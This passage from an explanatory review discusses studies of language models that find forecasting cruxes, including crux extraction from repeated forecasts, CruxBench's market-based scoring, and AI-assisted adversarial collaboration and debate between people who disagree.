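The shuffled figures differ between the rows partly because one forecast yields only about 12 cruxes for a basketball game and six for a Metaculus event. Reber and colleagues conclude that people making high-stakes decisions should compare many forecasts. The basketball results support this, since one forecast's cruxes covered only 29% of the observed ones, compared with 38% under shuffling. On Metaculus, cruxes from one forecast did about as well as a random sample of the observed ones, but 15 events are too few to rule out a modest shortfall.

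More forecasts also turned up more cruxes. In basketball, two forecasts produced about four distinct cruxes and nine produced about 28, with no sign that the list was close to complete. On average, five of the nine forecasts produced 61% of those cruxes. On Metaculus, the number levelled off at around five.

### What the mismatch means

The shuffled lists contain real cruxes from both methods, so an overlap below the shuffled figure doesn't mean the model did worse than guessing. Any consistent difference between the two lists pushes their overlap below that figure. The result therefore shows that the model names different questions from the ones on which forecasts vary, but it is little evidence of whether the model's questions are bad. Reber and colleagues think many of them may well bear on the outcome.

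The predicted cruxes are vaguer than the observed ones. In basketball, 32% of the predicted cruxes stated a value, such as a team's turnover rate, compared with 91% of the observed ones. When Reber and colleagues asked for equally specific cruxes, 97% of the new ones stated a value, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. The gap from the shuffled figure shrank from 25 points to 16 only because the shuffled figure fell. Two random halves of the observed cruxes overlapped 3.4 times as much as the predicted and observed lists did, so the observed cruxes can't simply have been too varied to match.

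The gap appeared in every model tested, including three open-weight models. Models were also barely better, if at all, at predicting their own cruxes than another model's. They seem to have had little inside knowledge of how they made their judgments, and people often explain their own judgments badly too.

These results have several limitations. The models were small, and Reber and colleagues tried only a few ways of prompting them. On Metaculus, the model that named cruxes in advance saw only the text of the question, so it was unlikely to anticipate a fact found in a later web search. The basketball test avoids this problem because the model read every scouting report before naming cruxes. But each forecast used only one report per team, so forecasts could disagree about a fact that one report mentioned and another left out. For example, one observed crux was whether Iowa State had forced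 23 turnovers in a game on 7 March, which anyone could have looked up because the game was already over.

The method also counts every crux equally, though forecasts may differ on a fact that would barely change the probability. Reber and colleagues leave weighting each crux by its value of information (VOI) to future work. If the cruxes the model missed would hardly move a forecast, the overlap figures greatly overstate how much missing them matters.

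### Scoring a crux with a market

CruxBench uses prices on the prediction market Polymarket as probabilities to measure how much a crux matters. Dai and colleagues chose 293 markets that had already closed, leaving out sports, cryptocurrencies and weather, and picked a period of up to 30 days for each. Eight models each read up to ten news articles from before the period and proposed one yes-or-no question that should be answered during it. Another model searched the news for the answer and the time it became known, and this model agreed with human checkers on 92.6% of a sample. Dai and colleagues then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the answer became known with its average in the 24 hours after.

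Calculating the VOI of one crux requires the market's probability after a yes and after a no, but only one of these ever happens. Dai and colleagues get around this by measuring how far the belief moved. If the price goes from p to p′, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two beliefs is

D = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)].

With H for entropy, as before, this can be rearranged as

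D = H(p) − H(p′) − (p′ − p) log₂[p/(1 − p)].

The first part, H(p) − H(p′), is the fall in uncertainty, and its average over the two possible answers is the VOI by definition. The last part averages to zero because its logarithm depends only on the earlier price, and in a coherent market the average later price equals the earlier one. The average divergence therefore equals the VOI.

For instance, Forecaster A in the earlier worked example gives the crux a 70% chance and the ultimate question a 22.5% chance. A's forecast on the ultimate question would rise to 30% if the crux resolved yes and fall to 5% if it resolved no.

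| Answer | Chance | New probability | Fall in entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 30% | −0.112 bits | 0.022 bits |
| No | 30% | 5% | 0.483 bits | 0.171 bits |
| **Average** | | | **0.066 bits** | **0.066 bits** |

Both averages equal the VOI found earlier. An observer would see only one row, and neither row gives the right answer for this crux. Over many cruxes, the errors cancel as long as yes and no come up as often as the market's probabilities imply. This is why CruxBench can score a model but not an individual question. Dai and colleagues prefer the divergence to the fall in entropy because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. A drop in the market's probability from 90% to 50%, for example, reflects a lot of new information but raises entropy.

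The method needs prices that don't drift in a predictable direction. Dai and colleagues checked this on 2,088 pairs of prices and found that, at every price level, the average later price was within a percentage point of the earlier one. It is harder to be sure that the crux caused the movement, because other news may have arrived on the same day.

### How well the models did

Only three of the eight models beat a baseline that picks the crux's resolution time at random. The table shows their scores, the weakest model's score, and two reference points. The last row uses the moment in each period when the market moved most, which nobody could reliably have known in advance.

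| | Average divergence | Average price change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 bits | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 bits | 2.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 bits | 2.3 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 bits | 1.9 points |
| Random time | 0.007 bits | 1.9 points |
| Best time in hindsight | 0.129 bits | 13.1 points |

The models' scores correlated at 0.90 with Epoch AI's index of general capability. This suggests that stronger models would find better cruxes, but the correlation is based on eight averages with wide, overlapping margins of error. Dai and colleagues also didn't correct their significance tests for comparing eight models with the baseline. Testing newer models on the same markets would be difficult because their training data may include the outcomes.

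The scores may understate how useful the questions are. About 64% of the cruxes resolved "no" because the deadline passed without the event happening. Traders usually expect this as the deadline approaches, so the price moves earlier and changes little on the last day.

Small differences in wording also had large effects on a question's score. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's question was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. When the police arrested two people on 25 October, the market rose from about 24% to 43%, and the first question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved the market very little, so the second question scored 0.002 bits. When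 two nearly identical questions both had numerical thresholds, the thresholds differed in 84% of cases. People looking for a crux together therefore have to agree on the question's wording as well as its topic.

To see whether the answers were useful, Dai and colleagues gave them to three other language models that were forecasting the same markets. With the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions, the forecasters' average Brier score, a measure of error, fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Answers to every model's questions reduced the error at least a little, and questions from higher-scoring models tended to help more. GPT-5.4 was an exception. Its questions ranked third on market movement but helped only modestly, apparently because many were about announcements and statements of intent, which can move a price without revealing much about the outcome.

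The test measured only how useful the answers were, since no real forecaster would have had them in advance, and it involved no human forecasters.

### Disagreement and importance

The two studies measure different properties of a question, and people who disagree need to know both. By the earlier calculation, the expected gap between two forecasters shrinks by the crux's average effect on their forecasts multiplied by the difference between the probabilities they assign to it. Reber and colleagues look for questions on which forecasts differ, but don't measure the effect. Dai and colleagues measure the effect on a market, but a market price combines traders' beliefs into one number, so it can't show who disagrees with whom.

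A model that scored well on CruxBench could therefore still be poor at finding what divides two people, because it might propose questions whose answers would move both of them in the same direction by the same amount. The methods could be combined. A model would first compare the forecasters' written reasons to find where they differ. The forecasters would then give their conditional probabilities for each difference, and the value of discrimination (VOD) would show which answers should bring them closer together.

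### Helping people who disagree

The clearest example of a language model helping opponents comes from psychology. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute between two groups of researchers about how people judge the share of minority faces in a display. People tend to overestimate that share, and the groups disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewer's own community.

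Language models extracted each side's claims, organised them to show the central disagreements, and drafted experiments that might settle them. The researchers refined the drafts, then preregistered and ran two experiments. People overestimated more when the minority in the display was also a minority where they lived. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

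Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this with a collaboration that had no AI help, so we don't know how much the models contributed. The convergence came after new data, which the opposed forecasters in the 2023 study of AI risk never got. Those forecasters also had plenty of ideas for cruxes without a model's help. They lacked a question that would resolve soon and matter to both sides, and generating more ideas faster may not produce one.

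*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) replaces the opponents with language model agents. Each agent argues for a theory, and the system designs experiments to distinguish between them. The test was a simulation with three theories of how people sort things into categories, so it can't show whether real opponents would accept the result.

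Other systems help people discuss a disagreement without looking for its source. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes an AI mediator that writes statements a whole group can support. In a study of 5,734 people, participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and they often moved towards a shared view. But a statement that everyone can accept may well leave out the crux, so forecasters would need a mediator designed to find it.

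Arguing with a model can improve a forecast, but it can also make it worse. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions* reports two experiments in which 807 adults made 4,564 predictions and discussed them with a model that either supported or criticised their reasoning. When the first prediction was wrong, people who talked to the critical model ended up more accurate than those who talked to the supportive one. Talking to a model made predictions worse if they were accurate to begin with. Someone forecasting the effects of superintelligence can't know whether their first prediction is accurate.

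Rahman et al. (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after watching AIs debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The advantage was 4–10%, and debate also helped sceptics who had started out wrong. Such a study needs claims whose truth the researchers already know. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, found that AI assistants made human forecasters more accurate, but the assistants advised on the answer and did not look for the point where two people disagree.

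None of these studies asked people who disagree about AI to find their cruxes with a model's help. The closest attempt is AMTAIR, Meyer's system for turning written arguments into causal maps. Its main complex test case is Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. According to Meyer's thesis chapter on its design, also titled *AMTAIR*, a person can check the extracted structure before the system adds the probabilities.

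That check is important because the system can miss links between claims. In the chapter *Discussion*, Meyer gives the example of a sentence saying that current methods might achieve alignment, but economic incentives make technical solutions look insufficient. The system might record one claim about alignment and another about incentives without connecting them. Two people could agree with both claims but disagree about the connection.

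The reviews of Carlsmith's report offer a ready-made test for any such tool, because several reviewers gave a probability for every premise and also wrote long comments. Researchers could give a model only Carlsmith's report and Lifland's comments, with the probabilities removed, and ask where Carlsmith and Lifland differ most. The correct answer would be alignment difficulty and disempowerment, as the log shares showed. The material has been public for years, so researchers would have to check that the model hadn't memorised the probabilities.

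### What carries over to human forecasters

The basketball and Metaculus results suggest that organisers should not rely only on asking people for their cruxes in advance, as conditional trees and double crux do. They could also have everyone write a full forecast and then compare the forecasts in pairs. A panel of nine produces only 36 pairs, which a model could easily read. We don't know whether people's cruxes are as hard to predict as a model's. An experienced forecaster who has argued about AI for years may predict their own cruxes much better than a small model predicts where its forecasts will vary.

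One model's repeated forecasts vary because of chance and because they use different evidence. Forecasts by several people also vary because people differ in training, values and starting assumptions, which they may leave out of what they write. Comparing texts can't reveal a difference that neither text mentions. Reber and colleagues say that only a study with people could show whether the cruxes they extract help anyone forecast better.

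Long-range questions are harder. CruxBench used markets that had closed by March 2026, and its cruxes had to resolve within weeks. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), which tested whether models forecast better after reviewing each other's work, also used 202 questions with known answers. No comparable feedback exists for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. A market on that question would give traders little reason to bet, since they would wait decades for their money and couldn't collect it if the catastrophe killed them.

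Comparing forecasts with one another doesn't fill the gap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems and a human superforecaster a question that runs until 2040. The systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and the human gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the ambiguous wording. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may have relied on similar evidence and assumptions, and nobody can score them for 14 years.

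The method of comparing repeated forecasts doesn't need an outcome, so researchers could apply it today to a question about 2100. It would list the points on which the forecasts differ but wouldn't show which of them matter. Human panels could help show this. The calculation behind CruxBench works for any coherent forecaster whose beliefs are recorded before and after a crux is answered, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel already repeats some of its questions. If the panel estimated the risk of catastrophe shortly before and after an evaluator's finding about dangerous capabilities, researchers could measure how far each side moved and whether the gap between them narrowed, though not whether either side had moved closer to the truth.
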